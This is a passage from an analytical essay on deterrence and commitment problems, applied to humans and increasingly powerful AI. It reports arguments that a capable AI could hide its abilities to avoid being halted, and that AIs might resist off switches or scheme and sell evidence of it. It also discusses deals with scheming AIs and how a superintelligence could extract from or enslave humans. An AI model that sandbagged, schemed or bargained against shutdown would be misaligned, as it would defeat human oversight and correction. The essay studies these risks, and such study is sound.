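In these models the strong agent's strength stays fixed and no agent dies. One programmer's informal simulation changes both assumptions. Its players play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which the payoffs depend on how many points each player already has, and a player that runs out of points dies. A player that defects first against an innocent partner is publicly labeled an "aggressor".

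An *Opportunist* defects against weaker players and otherwise plays tit-for-tat. An *Avenger* never defects first, never forgives a partner that does, and also attacks aggressors that have only harmed others. When Avengers took part, the cooperative strategies won if the game lasted long enough. Without them, a single Opportunist sometimes outlived everyone else. In a population of 150 with 60 players following cooperative strategies, about 15 of those 60 survived 200 rounds, compared with fewer than 1% of the others. When 50 Avengers faced 50 Opportunists, about 25 Avengers and no Opportunists survived on average.

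A milder strategy called Enforcer, which first defects against aggressors and then plays tit-for-tat, did not guarantee this result. In another version, players formed alliances, and half the time others mistook the victim of an attack for the attacker. Opportunists then won only slightly more often.

This is a toy model, and its results may depend on the programmer's choice of payoffs. But it illustrates how collective punishment can work when the strong can kill the weak, and how dangerous it can be for the punishers, since half of the Avengers died. The Avengers probably also benefit from the rule that players become stronger by winning points, because an Opportunist that attacks someone early on makes enemies before it has had time to become stronger than them.

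### How coalitions fail

A strong agent can bribe enough members of a coalition instead of defeating it, and this becomes cheaper as the agent grows stronger. In the first example, an agent with *s* = 1 would have to bribe seven of the ten members to leave fewer than four punishers. At *s* = 2 it would have to bribe three, and at *s* = 2.5 only one.

Boycotts also make bribes more tempting. When most merchants stay away, the few who return are worth more to the city, so it can offer them good terms and has reason to honour them. When the Hansa, the league of German trading towns, boycotted Bruges in 1358, the city offered special privileges to Cologne, a member town. The Hansa had threatened to permanently expel any town that broke the boycott, and Cologne refused. Bruges gave in two years later.

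The strong agent can also attack members one at a time. At *s* = 2, eight punishers are enough to deter it, but if it can eliminate three of the ten before the rest respond, the remaining seven are too few. Members therefore have to respond together to an attack on any one of them, as Avengers do, even though each may hope that the strong agent will stop at the first victim.

Agents who help a victim may become the next victim. In nine of Cason and Mui's games that leaders went on to dominate, the bribed subject had resisted alone in the first round. In eight of those nine, the leader then made that subject the new victim. When Cason and Mui hid from leaders which subject had resisted, bribed subjects resisted 30.2% of the time instead of 12.8%, and joint resistance rose from 8.4% to 24.8%. Secrecy protected people who would otherwise have been afraid to help, but it is harder to arrange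 if the strong agent can watch everyone.

A strong agent can also escape punishment by hiding the offence. If the group notices only half of all violations, the strong agent expects to lose only half of *L* and half of *F*. The group then needs 9*s* punishers instead of 4*s*, so ten agents fail to deter it once *s* exceeds about 1.1. In Greif's model, the guild is more likely to notice an offence that affects more merchants, which gives a ruler reason to cheat a few at a time. Members may also not join in a punishment if they cannot tell whether a promise was broken. When the Hansa made peace with Bruges in 1360, it had its privileges written out in enough detail to rule out "one-sided interpretations".

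Finally, the strong agent may grow faster than the group. If it begins at *s* = 1 and becomes 20% stronger every year, ten agents can deter it for only five years. If the group also grows by 5% a year, deterrence lasts one more year. To keep deterring the strong agent, the group has to recruit as fast as it grows, find weapons that work regardless of strength, or win over another strong agent. Better coordination can delay the failure but can't prevent it, because eventually even unanimous punishment would be too weak.

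## What happens when both sides know that power is shifting?

In the last example, ten agents can deter the growing agent for only five years. If everyone can foresee this, conflict may start even during those five years. The growing agent has less to gain from a relationship it will soon not need, and the others have reason to act against it while they still can.

### Cooperation with an end date

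Suppose the farmer with the tractor has ordered a digging machine, and she and her neighbour both know that it will arrive in ten weeks. After that she won't need his help. In week ten she has no future help to lose, so she is better off accepting his day of work and giving none in return. He can work this out, so he stays at home that week. But then neither has any help to lose by cheating in week nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier week. Cooperation *unravels backwards* from the last week to the first, and would do so even if the machine were ten years away.

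The argument assumes that both care only about their own payoffs and are certain about the date and about each other's reasoning. Altruistic punishment can interrupt it. If the other villagers are sure to punish cheating in week ten with a fine larger than the value of a day's work, both will help that week, so both have something to lose by cheating in week nine. Villagers who cared only about money would not impose the fines, but many students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment paid to punish people they would never meet again. Punishers like these could also restrain the farmer after the machine arrives, because the machine doesn't protect her from fines, but they could not restrain an agent whose new power also protected it from fines.

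Often neither side knows when the strong agent will become immune, meaning that its partner can no longer leave it worse off for cheating. Suppose this has a chance *h* of happening in each round. The relationship continues to the next round only if the two meet again and the strong agent has not become immune, so the effective continuation probability is *w*(1 − *h*). The table applies this to the donation game between unequal partners, with *w* = 0.9.

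| Inequality α | Continuation probability the strong partner needs | Reciprocity survives if *h* is below about |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.11 |

At α = 0.3, the strong partner keeps helping even if it expects to become immune in about three rounds, as long as it doesn't know which round it will be. A round lasts as long as the weak partner takes to notice cheating and respond, so a slower response raises *h*, the chance of immunity per round. If the chance of immunity is 5% a month, *h* is 0.05 when the weak partner takes a month to respond and 0.46 when it takes a year. At 0.46, reciprocity fails even if *w* is still 0.9.

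### Attacking before the balance changes

The mildest thing a declining agent can do is refuse further help. It may also use force while it still has a good chance of winning. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed how this can lead to war between two states that agree on how strong each is and would both prefer a lasting compromise. The compromise fails because of a *commitment problem*, meaning that one of them will later have reason to break it.

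In each period of the model, two states divide benefits worth 1. If they fight a war, the winner takes all the benefits from then on. Let *p*₁ be the declining side's chance of winning now and *p*₂ its chance from the next period onwards. The discount factor δ is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period, and *c* is the cost of fighting, spread evenly over all periods.

If the declining side attacks now, it can expect *p*₁ − *c* per period on average. If it waits, the most that the rising side can give it in the first period is everything, which contributes 1 − δ to the average. After that, the rising side will offer only just enough to prevent a war, which is *p*₂ − *c*. So the declining side attacks if

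*p*₁ − *c* > (1 − δ) + δ(*p*₂ − *c*)

Fearon writes the same condition in terms of the rising side's chances, with the cost of war as a single sum. With *p*₁ = 0.6, *c* = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, the left side of the condition is 0.5, and the declining side attacks if *p*₂ will be below about 0.54. A drop of six percentage points is enough to make it attack, even though its cost of war equals one full period's benefits.

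The losses from war deter so little because the rising side makes the offers. It offers only what the declining side could get by fighting, so it keeps everything that peace saves. In the version of the model in Powell (2006), *War as a Commitment Problem*, the declining side makes the offers and war destroys a fraction of the benefits. If that fraction is a tenth and the other numbers stay the same, the declining side attacks only if *p*₂ will fall below about 0.43.

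Powell also gives a more general rule, that bargaining fails when the shift in power in one period is worth more than peace would save. With δ = 0.9, all present and future benefits are worth 10 today, and war would destroy 1 of that. The rising side could expect 3.6 from fighting now. If the declining side's chance of winning drops to 0.4, the rising side could expect 5.4 from fighting in the next period, which is worth 4.86 today. That is 1.26 more than it could expect from fighting now, and peace saves only 1, so no promise the rising side would later keep can satisfy the declining side.

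In these models, the declining side attacks because it expects to have to accept worse terms in peacetime. Neither state is greedy, mistaken or afraid of a surprise attack. Fearon finds some of this reasoning in 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid war, but once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had little choice about accepting a more aggressive Russian policy. Fearon doubts that this problem caused the war by itself, but thinks it made German leaders more willing to risk one.

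A concession can also cause the shift in power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because the Finns thought Stalin would use them to demand more. A war followed that both sides had wanted to avoid. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, sees the same difficulty in bargaining with AI systems over an off switch or the right to improve themselves. An AI that accepts an off switch becomes weaker in every later negotiation, as do humans who let an AI improve itself.

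Repeated dealings do not solve the problem if a single betrayal can be fatal. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can rely on tit-for-tat, however long they expect to be neighbours, because whoever is shot dead cannot retaliate.

### What can make a promise credible?

The simplest remedy is to slow the shift. In Powell's version, if the declining side's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.4 in a single period, it can expect 5.4 from attacking and at most 5.14 from waiting, so it attacks. If its chance falls to 0.5 first and to 0.4 a period later, waiting is worth about 5.63, and there is no war. The delay gives the rising side another period in which to make concessions that prevent war.

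But slowing the shift does not protect the declining side's position. In both cases, it can keep only 46% of the benefits once its chance of winning has fallen to 0.4. Powell describes a related result by Fearon, in which two states bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger. If each concession changes the balance only slightly, one state can give up piece after piece without either state choosing to fight.

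For AI, Goldstein suggests limiting the growth of capabilities and preventing AI systems from improving AI systems. But someone has to know when an AI is approaching the limits and enforce them. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models humans who can halt development after a first period. They halt it if they expect worse terms later, even when both sides could have gained from a binding agreement to continue. If humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a highly capable AI has reason to hide its abilities, provided that hiding them is easy and likely to work. This applies even to an AI that shares human goals, if it values being allowed to continue. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

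A rising state can also give away some of its new strength to avoid being attacked. In earlier centuries, a European state that gained territory was sometimes expected to let its rivals gain some too, a practice known as compensation. This works only for power that one side can hand over. A state can give up a province, but it is less clear how an agent could hand over an advantage in intelligence.

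The rising side can also leave something valuable with the declining side as a bond, as when a medieval king sent a son to live at a rival's court. The bond has to be worth at least as much as the rising side would gain by breaking its promise. In the first version of the model, if *p*₂ will be 0.3, the declining side can expect a total of 5 from attacking and at most 2.8 from waiting. To prevent the attack, the rising side has to promise extra benefits worth about 2.4 in the next period, so it needs a bond worth about two and a half periods' benefits. A larger shift requires a larger bond. The shift may also make the rising side strong enough to take the bond back.

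Fearon notes that a third party could solve the problem if it could guarantee agreements. This guarantor would be a third-party punisher, so it would have to notice a breach, care about it and be able to hurt the offender. It also has to be stronger than the rising side *will become*, since a guarantor that is strong enough today may later need protection itself. And if the guarantor is much stronger than both sides, they need a reason to trust it. Mohseni raises this problem for laws meant to protect humans after they have lost power over AI. If another AI enforces the laws, humans depend on whether that AI cares about them.

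Agreement may be easier to reach before either side knows which will become more powerful. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* gives the example of the United States and China agreeing on a fixed division of future resources while either might still gain a decisive advantage from AI. Both have a reason to sign because either might lose. The eventual winner no longer has that reason to comply, so the proposal also includes automated monitoring and enforcement.

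Better ways of making commitments can also do harm. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI systems able to bind themselves to a promise could use the same ability for extortion. A threat becomes credible if its maker cannot back down, even when carrying it out would leave the maker much worse off.

Finally, the rising side can agree to institutions that shift power permanently. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson use this idea to explain why elites gave poorer citizens the vote. The citizens are the declining side because their ability to revolt is temporary. An elite can promise them lower taxes or a share of its wealth, but it will have no reason to keep that promise once the danger has passed. The vote gives citizens a say in later decisions. Powell finds the same mechanism in this model as in preventive war.

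Acemoglu and Robinson also studied coups. Democracy protects citizens only as long as it is hard to overthrow. An elite that depends on soldiers, officials and workers risks a great deal by cancelling elections, since many of these people may refuse to cooperate. An agent that needed none of them would risk much less.

### Would a young AI keep its promise?

An AI that humans can still shut down might be able to grow into a superintelligence, a system far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. It could offer humans a deal in which they let it grow and it later devotes a large share of what it gains to making the future good for them. Both sides might prefer this deal to a shutdown, but nobody could force the AI to keep its promise once it had grown.

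*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises humans to refuse deals that rely on a superintelligence's promise to share. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it would have no reason to keep its promise, because humans could not punish it and would have nothing it needed. In the deterrence condition, *L* and *F* would both be close to zero, while *g* would be everything it had promised to share.

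The AI might still keep its word because it valued doing so. Yudkowsky and Soares think people often value this because of an accident of evolution. A good reputation is useful, but its benefits come late, and natural selection could more easily produce a general dislike of cheating than a habit of keeping promises only when doing so is useful. They doubt that AI training would have the same result. If it did produce a preference for keeping promises, they expect a superintelligence to satisfy that preference in some strange way that did humans no good, much as people satisfy an evolved taste for energy-rich food with ice cream.

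Yudkowsky and Soares add that human honour is itself unreliable when one side becomes much stronger. European powers broke treaties with Native American peoples once those peoples could no longer resist, and drove them off land that the treaties had left to them. In Yudkowsky and Soares's account, the game had reached its last round from the Europeans' point of view. Some Europeans did mostly keep their agreements, though, and some rulers rewarded foreign supporters generously.

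Even an AI that could bind itself would have trouble proving it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humans to someone buying a used car for $8,000 that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The purchase makes sense only if the car is more than 80% likely to work, but a dishonest seller who notices that the buyer can't judge cars will bring out a broken one. An AI could offer humans tools for checking its intentions, but humans would then have to check the tools. A sincere AI might also be wrong about what it will want later, and might no longer feel bound by its earlier promises.

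In principle, agents that understand each other well enough can solve this problem. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, designed a program called FairBot that plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma after reading its opponent's code. It cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots always cooperate, although neither can punish the other afterwards. To use this method, humans would have to predict which young AIs would later keep their promises, and release only those. An AI would then have a reason to become one that keeps its promises. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans are far from being able to make such predictions.

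Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about incentives is strong because it follows from the AI's immunity and needs no assumptions about how the AI thinks. Their argument about honour is less certain because it is a forecast of what training will produce. The two arguments are connected because when *L* and *F* are close to zero, even a modest preference for keeping promises can determine whether the AI keeps a deal, if doing so requires little enough sacrifice. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs trained to talk like honourable people may keep deals, but expect this behaviour to break down as AIs become much more capable. Their conclusion depends mainly on whether it does.

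Mohseni is more open to the possibility of a binding agreement, but expects one to become harder to make over time. The agreement would have to bind an AI that may be able to outthink whoever enforces it, and its terms would depend on how much bargaining power humans have when they negotiate. Mohseni concludes that humans should develop ways to commit AI to future terms while they can still halt AI development.

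### Deals with AIs that will stay weak

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* avoids part of the problem by proposing deals with a different kind of AI, one that secretly works against its developers but has at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI also expects to be replaced by more capable successors, which probably won't share its goals. Developers could pay it to reveal its misalignment, report security flaws or stop sabotaging safety research.

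A deal with an early AI reverses the commitment problem, because the AI is now the declining side. It gives up its secrets first and will have little power when payment is due. Redwood Research therefore sees the credibility of human promises as the main obstacle. It suggests paying a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI's interests, and holding most of the money until humans can better judge whether the AI kept its side of the deal. The AI then has reason to want humans to stay in control, because otherwise it may never be paid.

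A higher offer can make up for some mistrust. An AI that has a 1% chance of taking control, and values resources in proportion to their amount, should accept slightly more than 1% of future resources if it is certain to receive them. If it thinks there is only a 25% chance that humans will keep the deal, it needs an offer of more than 4%. But an implausibly large offer may make the AI suspicious. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* points out that a single company has no authority to give away the distant future on humanity's behalf.

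AIs have particular reasons to be suspicious of human offers, because developers control what AIs see and often test them with invented scenarios. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* argues that developers should sometimes refrain from lying to AIs so that AIs can believe real offers. Legal rights for AIs could also make human promises easier to enforce.

*A taxonomy of barriers* favors trades that both sides can complete and check quickly. For example, an AI could show developers how it had cheated on a safety test and immediately receive something the developers could not take back. It could not prove in the same way that it would never try to seize power. So these trades can give humans evidence that helps them control later systems, but they can't guarantee that a later system will share its gains.

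Some evidence suggests that offers can change what an AI does. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of the AI company Anthropic let the model Claude 3 Opus object to tasks instead of deceiving the experimenters. They offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice if it did. The model accepted more than 75% of the time, and the researchers made the donation. But the money had no more effect than an offer to take its objections to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on the welfare of AI models. The model may have wanted to be heard, or it may have been following its training to be cooperative. In either case, it had no prospect of becoming too powerful to punish.

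Payments can also encourage the behaviour they are meant to expose. In Transformer's example, a developer offers $5,000 for each piece of evidence that an AI has schemed. An AI that wanted the money could scheme, keep the evidence and sell it.

Timing may limit these deals more than how much the AI would have to be offered. While developers can fully control an AI, they have little need to offer it anything, and once it is likely to win a conflict, they may be unable to offer it enough. *A taxonomy of barriers* warns that if capabilities grow very quickly, there may be almost no time between these two stages. Slower growth would therefore also help here by giving humans more time to negotiate with an AI that still needs their agreement.

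## How do today's AI agents respond to reciprocity and punishment?

Reciprocity and punishment can restrain an AI only if the AI changes its behaviour in response. Researchers test this by having language models, the systems behind chatbots, play games that economists use with human volunteers. Some models respond to incentives roughly as the deterrence condition predicts. Others punish in ways that reduce cooperation, or copy what people do in famous experiments even when doing so no longer benefits them.

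### Repetition, reputation and contracts

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison. It tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four social dilemmas, and told each model to earn as many points as it could. In its prisoner's dilemma, both players got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the other player got 0.

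When the models played only once, all except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. The researchers then tried four changes to the rules:

- The same partners met repeatedly, with a 0.8 chance of another round.
- Partners changed every round, but each player saw its new partner's record.
- Players could let a mediator decide for them. This was a program with a published rule, such as cooperating if everyone used it and defecting otherwise.
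- Players could agree on a contract that attached payments to certain actions. For example, if a defector has to pay 2 to a cooperating partner, it ends up with 1 instead of 3, and cooperating becomes the better choice.

The table shows average earnings on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulated population in which models that earned more became more common.

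| Rules | Average earnings | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Same partner, repeated | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with their records | 0.32 | not tested |
| New partners, with longer records | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all four changes can sustain full cooperation. Reputation probably did worst because a good record brought little benefit, so an agent that had one lost little by defecting. Models defected 80 to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet.

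Contracts worked best, but the game enforced them, so no player could refuse to pay. Outside the laboratory, someone has to be strong enough to collect the payment.

In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) combined repeated play with competition between two teams of three. Phi4, a small model, cooperated 21% of the time with repeated play alone, 13% with team competition alone and 43% with both. Qwen3's rates were 22%, 23% and 32%. A third model, Cogito, cooperated most with team competition alone. The researchers ran each condition only five times per model.

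The instructions also differed between versions, which makes the increase hard to interpret. In the combined version, the researchers told agents to raise their team's score as well as their own. Cooperating with a teammate always raises the team's score, because the pair's total goes from 5 to 6 if the teammate cooperates and from 2 to 5 if it defects. An agent that followed the instruction would cooperate with teammates even if it never expected to meet them again, and most of the increase came from games between teammates.

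### People with an AI partner

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2. Each player earned 30 per round for mutual cooperation and 17 for mutual defection, while a lone defector earned 37. Defecting on a cooperator therefore gained a player 7 once but could lose them 13 in every later round. A 0.35 probability of another round was enough to make cooperation stable, and the actual probability was 0.8.

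In repeated games with an AI, people cooperated in 49% of rounds without communication and in 84% when they could chat freely with the AI before each game. Chatting before every round raised the rate by less than one more percentage point. Cooperation was already worthwhile without the chat, so talking probably helped people settle on it. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least 90% of games and rarely defected first.

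Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) note in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* that people may expect a machine to cooperate but feel less obliged to cooperate in return. Anwar and Georgalos found no sign of this when people could chat before every round. People cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with another person, although the gap was no longer clear by the last three games.

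But people were also less careful with the AI. Tit-for-tat was the most common strategy with a human partner, used by 40% of people, but it disappeared with the AI. Instead, 40% cooperated unconditionally with the AI, compared with 15% with a human. People also carried out only about half of their threats to punish. There was so little defection that Anwar and Georgalos could not cleanly separate unconditional cooperators from people who would have retaliated against defection. If the estimates are right, many people gave the AI no incentive to cooperate and relied on it to cooperate anyway.

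### Models that can pay to punish

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted Gürerk's experiment, in which players choose whether to join a group with rewards and punishment. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds and received 20 tokens per round to keep or contribute. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three from the punished player.

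| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|
| People in Gürerk's experiment | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0 |
| o3-mini, highest reasoning setting | 12.6 | 0.88 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 0.60 |

Llama contributed as much as people did but hardly punished anyone, so fear of punishment probably doesn't explain its cooperation. The last three models in the table are reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. They contributed less, and o3-mini, which punished the most relative to its rewards, earned less than it would have if nobody had contributed. Reasoning may not be the cause, because newer models in Tewolde and colleagues' single games defected whether or not they reasoned first.

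Punishment reduced cooperation in two other studies, although both used the same payoffs as Fehr and Gächter, who found that punishment increased cooperation among students. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested small models that run on a single graphics card. When players could punish, final contributions fell in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, in one case by about half of the amount each player could contribute. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent the most on punishment and did not change in the two models that never punished.

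Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested six sizes of the model Qwen 2.5 and found that the option to punish lowered contributions by a smaller amount, 0.25 to 2.3 tokens out of 20. In people, the same option raises final contributions by about 12 tokens. Three of the six sizes punished high contributors more than low ones, and only the largest clearly punished low contributors more. In people, such antisocial punishment can be revenge by free riders, but two of these three sizes already punished high contributors in the first round, before there was anything to avenge.

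Models also punish as bystanders. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 agents, based on four models, with 1,017 people. Each participant watched one player divide 30 points with another, and could then reduce the divider's earnings to nothing by giving up a set number of their own 10 points, from 0 to 9. The models punished more often than people did. People punished more when the split was less equal, and less when they had to give up more points. The models punished a split of 16 to 14 almost as readily as one of 20 to 10, and the number of points they had to give up affected them less. GPT-3.5 even punished more when it had to give up more.

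Points in a prompt are of no use to a model, so the result is weak evidence of whether such bystanders would punish when they had something real to lose. Their apparent indifference to losses may therefore not make them ideal for deterring cheats.

### Memory or incentives?

Language models learn from text that includes many descriptions of games about cooperation and punishment. A model that refuses an unfair offer may be weighing the payoffs, or it may be repeating what people did in published experiments. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in most games, so researchers have to change the payoffs until the familiar response is no longer advantageous to tell them apart.

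Bin Tareaf altered the ultimatum game, which Henrich and colleagues also used. In the original game, a player who refuses an offer gets nothing, yet people tend to refuse offers below about a third of the total. In the altered version, with 100 points to share, a player who refused received 40, so anyone who cared only about points would refuse every offer below 40 and accept anything higher. Of twelve models, only the one trained for reasoning did so. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, a cutoff close to the one people use in the original game. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when refusing would have given it 40.

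In another of Bin Tareaf's variants, cooperation always earned more than defection. Qwen3-32B cooperated in the first nine rounds, then defected in 32% of final rounds, as though it were still playing the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Teo found the opposite error in Qwen 2.5, which did not defect in the last round of a public goods game even when the prompt announced it. It did contribute more when the game had no fixed end. Teo concludes that the model recognises the type of game but does not reason backwards from its end, so cooperation between such models may not unravel when the end date is known.

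Sensitivity to wording is another warning sign. One model's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points when Bin Tareaf listed the two possible actions in the opposite order.

Varying the continuation probability should also help, but only if the values lie on both sides of the threshold above which cooperation is worthwhile. Tewolde and colleagues tried 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in their prisoner's dilemma and found little difference in cooperation between repeated partners. Cooperating in this game lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2, so the threshold is 0.5, and all three values were above it. The result therefore doesn't show that the agents are indifferent to the future. A test at 0.3 would be more informative.

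The contracts that the models wrote themselves are better evidence that they respond to incentives. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good for a player as defection, whatever the others did, which would be hard to achieve just by recalling how people play. In their written reasoning, the models also justified most of their decisions by their own payoffs. The evidence that models merely imitate people comes mainly from much smaller models, so it may not apply to stronger ones.

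### Artificial agents in a population

Researchers can rule out imitation by training agents without any text. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025), in *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, put five such agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where they learned by trial and error. Punishment by victims promoted cooperation when punishing a defector left the punisher 2 points better off, so it was not altruistic. Punishment by third parties led to more cooperation, and combining the two led to the most, but the agents earned more when only victims could punish.

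The simulation's software identified the defectors, raised the reputation of any agent that punished them and lowered the reputation of any agent that punished a cooperator. The agents therefore never had to agree on what counted as cheating, as people have to do.

*Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires and Santos, 2025) studies what happens without such agreement. Suppose Anna refuses to help Ben because he has cheated someone. An observer who does not know about the cheating sees only that Anna refused, and may then refuse to help her. In Pires and Santos's mathematical model, 100 simulated people play the donation game and each forms a private opinion of the others. Even when the recipient gains three times what the helper gives up, such misunderstandings nearly eliminate cooperation under three of the four rules studied for judging others.

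They then add an artificial agent that always helps those it considers good and refuses everyone else. It deals with many people directly, so it can tell cheats from helpers better than they can. Its choices also affect how people judge one another. Under a lenient rule, which condemns only those who refuse to help someone in good standing, cooperation becomes common even if people seldom meet the agent. Under two stricter rules, people must meet the agent more often, but cooperation then rises sharply until almost everyone cooperates. An artificial agent that helps everybody does not have this effect, and under two of the rules it reduces cooperation.

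Once people meet the agent often enough, most of them start to help everyone and leave the agent to refuse cheats. This works in the model because the agent's strategy never changes. If it could change, people who no longer refused anyone would be easy to exploit, and the agent itself would exploit them.

### Agents that cannot be punished

None of the experiments described here gives one AI agent more power to punish than another, or makes any agent immune to retaliation while the relationship continues. The closest is a trust game in *CoopEval*, where only the second player can gain by cheating, taking 20 instead of 10. But the first player can then stop investing, which leaves the second with 4 or less per round, so the second player still has a lot to lose.

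In games played only once, an agent is closer to being immune from punishment, because its partner can't respond afterwards. Recent models nearly always defected in these games, but the researchers had told them to maximise their own points, so the results don't show whether the models would be selfish without that instruction. Such selfishness is what would make immunity dangerous. An experiment could leave the goal open and let one agent impose fines of 4 and the other fines of 1, as Bone and colleagues did with people. It could then gradually reduce what the stronger agent gains from future cooperation, and change the payoffs enough to rule out imitation.

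Even a test that gives a model power over its partner would have small stakes. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), for example, Li and Shirado offer a model the chance to give up 6 points to take 30 from a partner who cannot retaliate, but neither player can lose anything outside the game. The developers can also retrain or shut down either model whatever the score, so a model that treats a weaker player well has still not shown how it would behave if nobody could correct it.

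## Could humans restrain a superintelligence through trade and sanctions?

Nobody can run an experiment on an AI that humans can no longer correct, so arguments about how it would treat people rest on theory. Economists have long studied the similar question of why kings and warlords, though often much stronger than the people they lived off, did not always take everything. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) applies this work to a superintelligence that places no value on human welfare. In the paper's example, the AI's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it needs zinc, which humans own.

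Thompson argues that such an AI would still respond to incentives. Whatever its goal, it will achieve more if it wastes less, so it will get its zinc in the way that uses the fewest resources. It will therefore trade, or at least hold back, when doing so uses fewer resources than theft. Thompson considers four cases, starting with one in which humans are still fairly strong.

### Sanctions that humans can still impose

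In the first case, governments can punish the AI by fining it, limiting its electricity and computing power, or cutting it off from the internet. Suppose the AI gains 100 by stealing zinc and 40 by buying it, but ends up with a net loss of 50 if it steals and humans punish it. It will buy the zinc if it expects punishment. The threat is credible only if humans lose less by punishing the theft than by letting it pass. If punishing would lose them 10, they will do it when letting the theft pass would lose them 30, but not when it would lose them only 5.

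Thompson compares this to how societies tolerate some crime because perfect enforcement would cost too much. But an AI could exploit that tolerance by replacing one theft of 30 with six thefts of 5. Altruistic punishment would help prevent this. In Thompson's account, humans punish only when they gain from it, whereas many students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment punished even though it cost them money. An AI that expected people to do the same would have reason to avoid small thefts too.

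Thompson also treats humanity as a single player, which leaves out the second-order free-rider problem. In the other three cases, Thompson assumes the AI can evade or undo every sanction, so willingness to punish achieves nothing.

### Taking a share instead of everything

In the second case, several equally strong AIs each control a territory. If the local AI seizes everything, people move what they can to a rival's territory. The AI may therefore do better by regularly taking a share small enough that people stay.

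Let *S* be what the AI gets in the period when it seizes everything, *s* what it gets in each later period after people have moved away, and *T* the regular share. As before, δ is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period. The AI prefers the share if

*T*/(1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ)

Multiplying by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*)

This is the deterrence condition without punishment, where the gain from cheating, *g*, is *S* − *T*, and the future loss, *L*, is (*T* − *s*) × δ/(1 − δ).

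With *S* = 100, *T* = 30 and *s* = 10, δ has to be at least 0.78. At δ = 0.8, for example, the AI would gain 70 immediately by seizing everything but lose future income worth 80. If *S* is 1,000 and nothing else changes, it would gain 970 and still lose only 80, and the threshold rises to 0.98. People are therefore protected by the income that would stop if they left, and they are less safe when they own more that the AI could take and use without them.

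Fleeing a superintelligence also works only if a rival would take less. Thompson suggests that a rival might have less use for zinc or be more benevolent. But the rivals could agree not to compete, and people cannot take farmland or mines with them.

In the third case, people have nowhere to go because a single AI controls everything. Thompson draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a lasting hold on people has an "encompassing interest" in what they produce. A passing bandit takes all the grain in a village, while one who settles there leaves enough for people to replant. The formula is the same, but *s* is now low because people who expect to lose everything stop producing a surplus.

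Such an AI might even limit its own power, for instance by fixing its tax rate, so that people would dare to invest. Medieval rulers helped foreign merchants organise for a similar reason, but those merchants could stay at home, while people ruled by a single AI could only work less.

Restraint of this kind may leave people poor. Suppose they would produce 100 if the AI took nothing, and that their output falls in proportion to the share it takes. The AI gets the most by taking half. People then produce 50 and keep 25. Thompson accepts that enslavement also fits the model, and expects a patient slave-owning AI to provide food, healthcare and education if these increased what it could extract. By the same reasoning, it would have no reason to keep alive people too old or ill to work.

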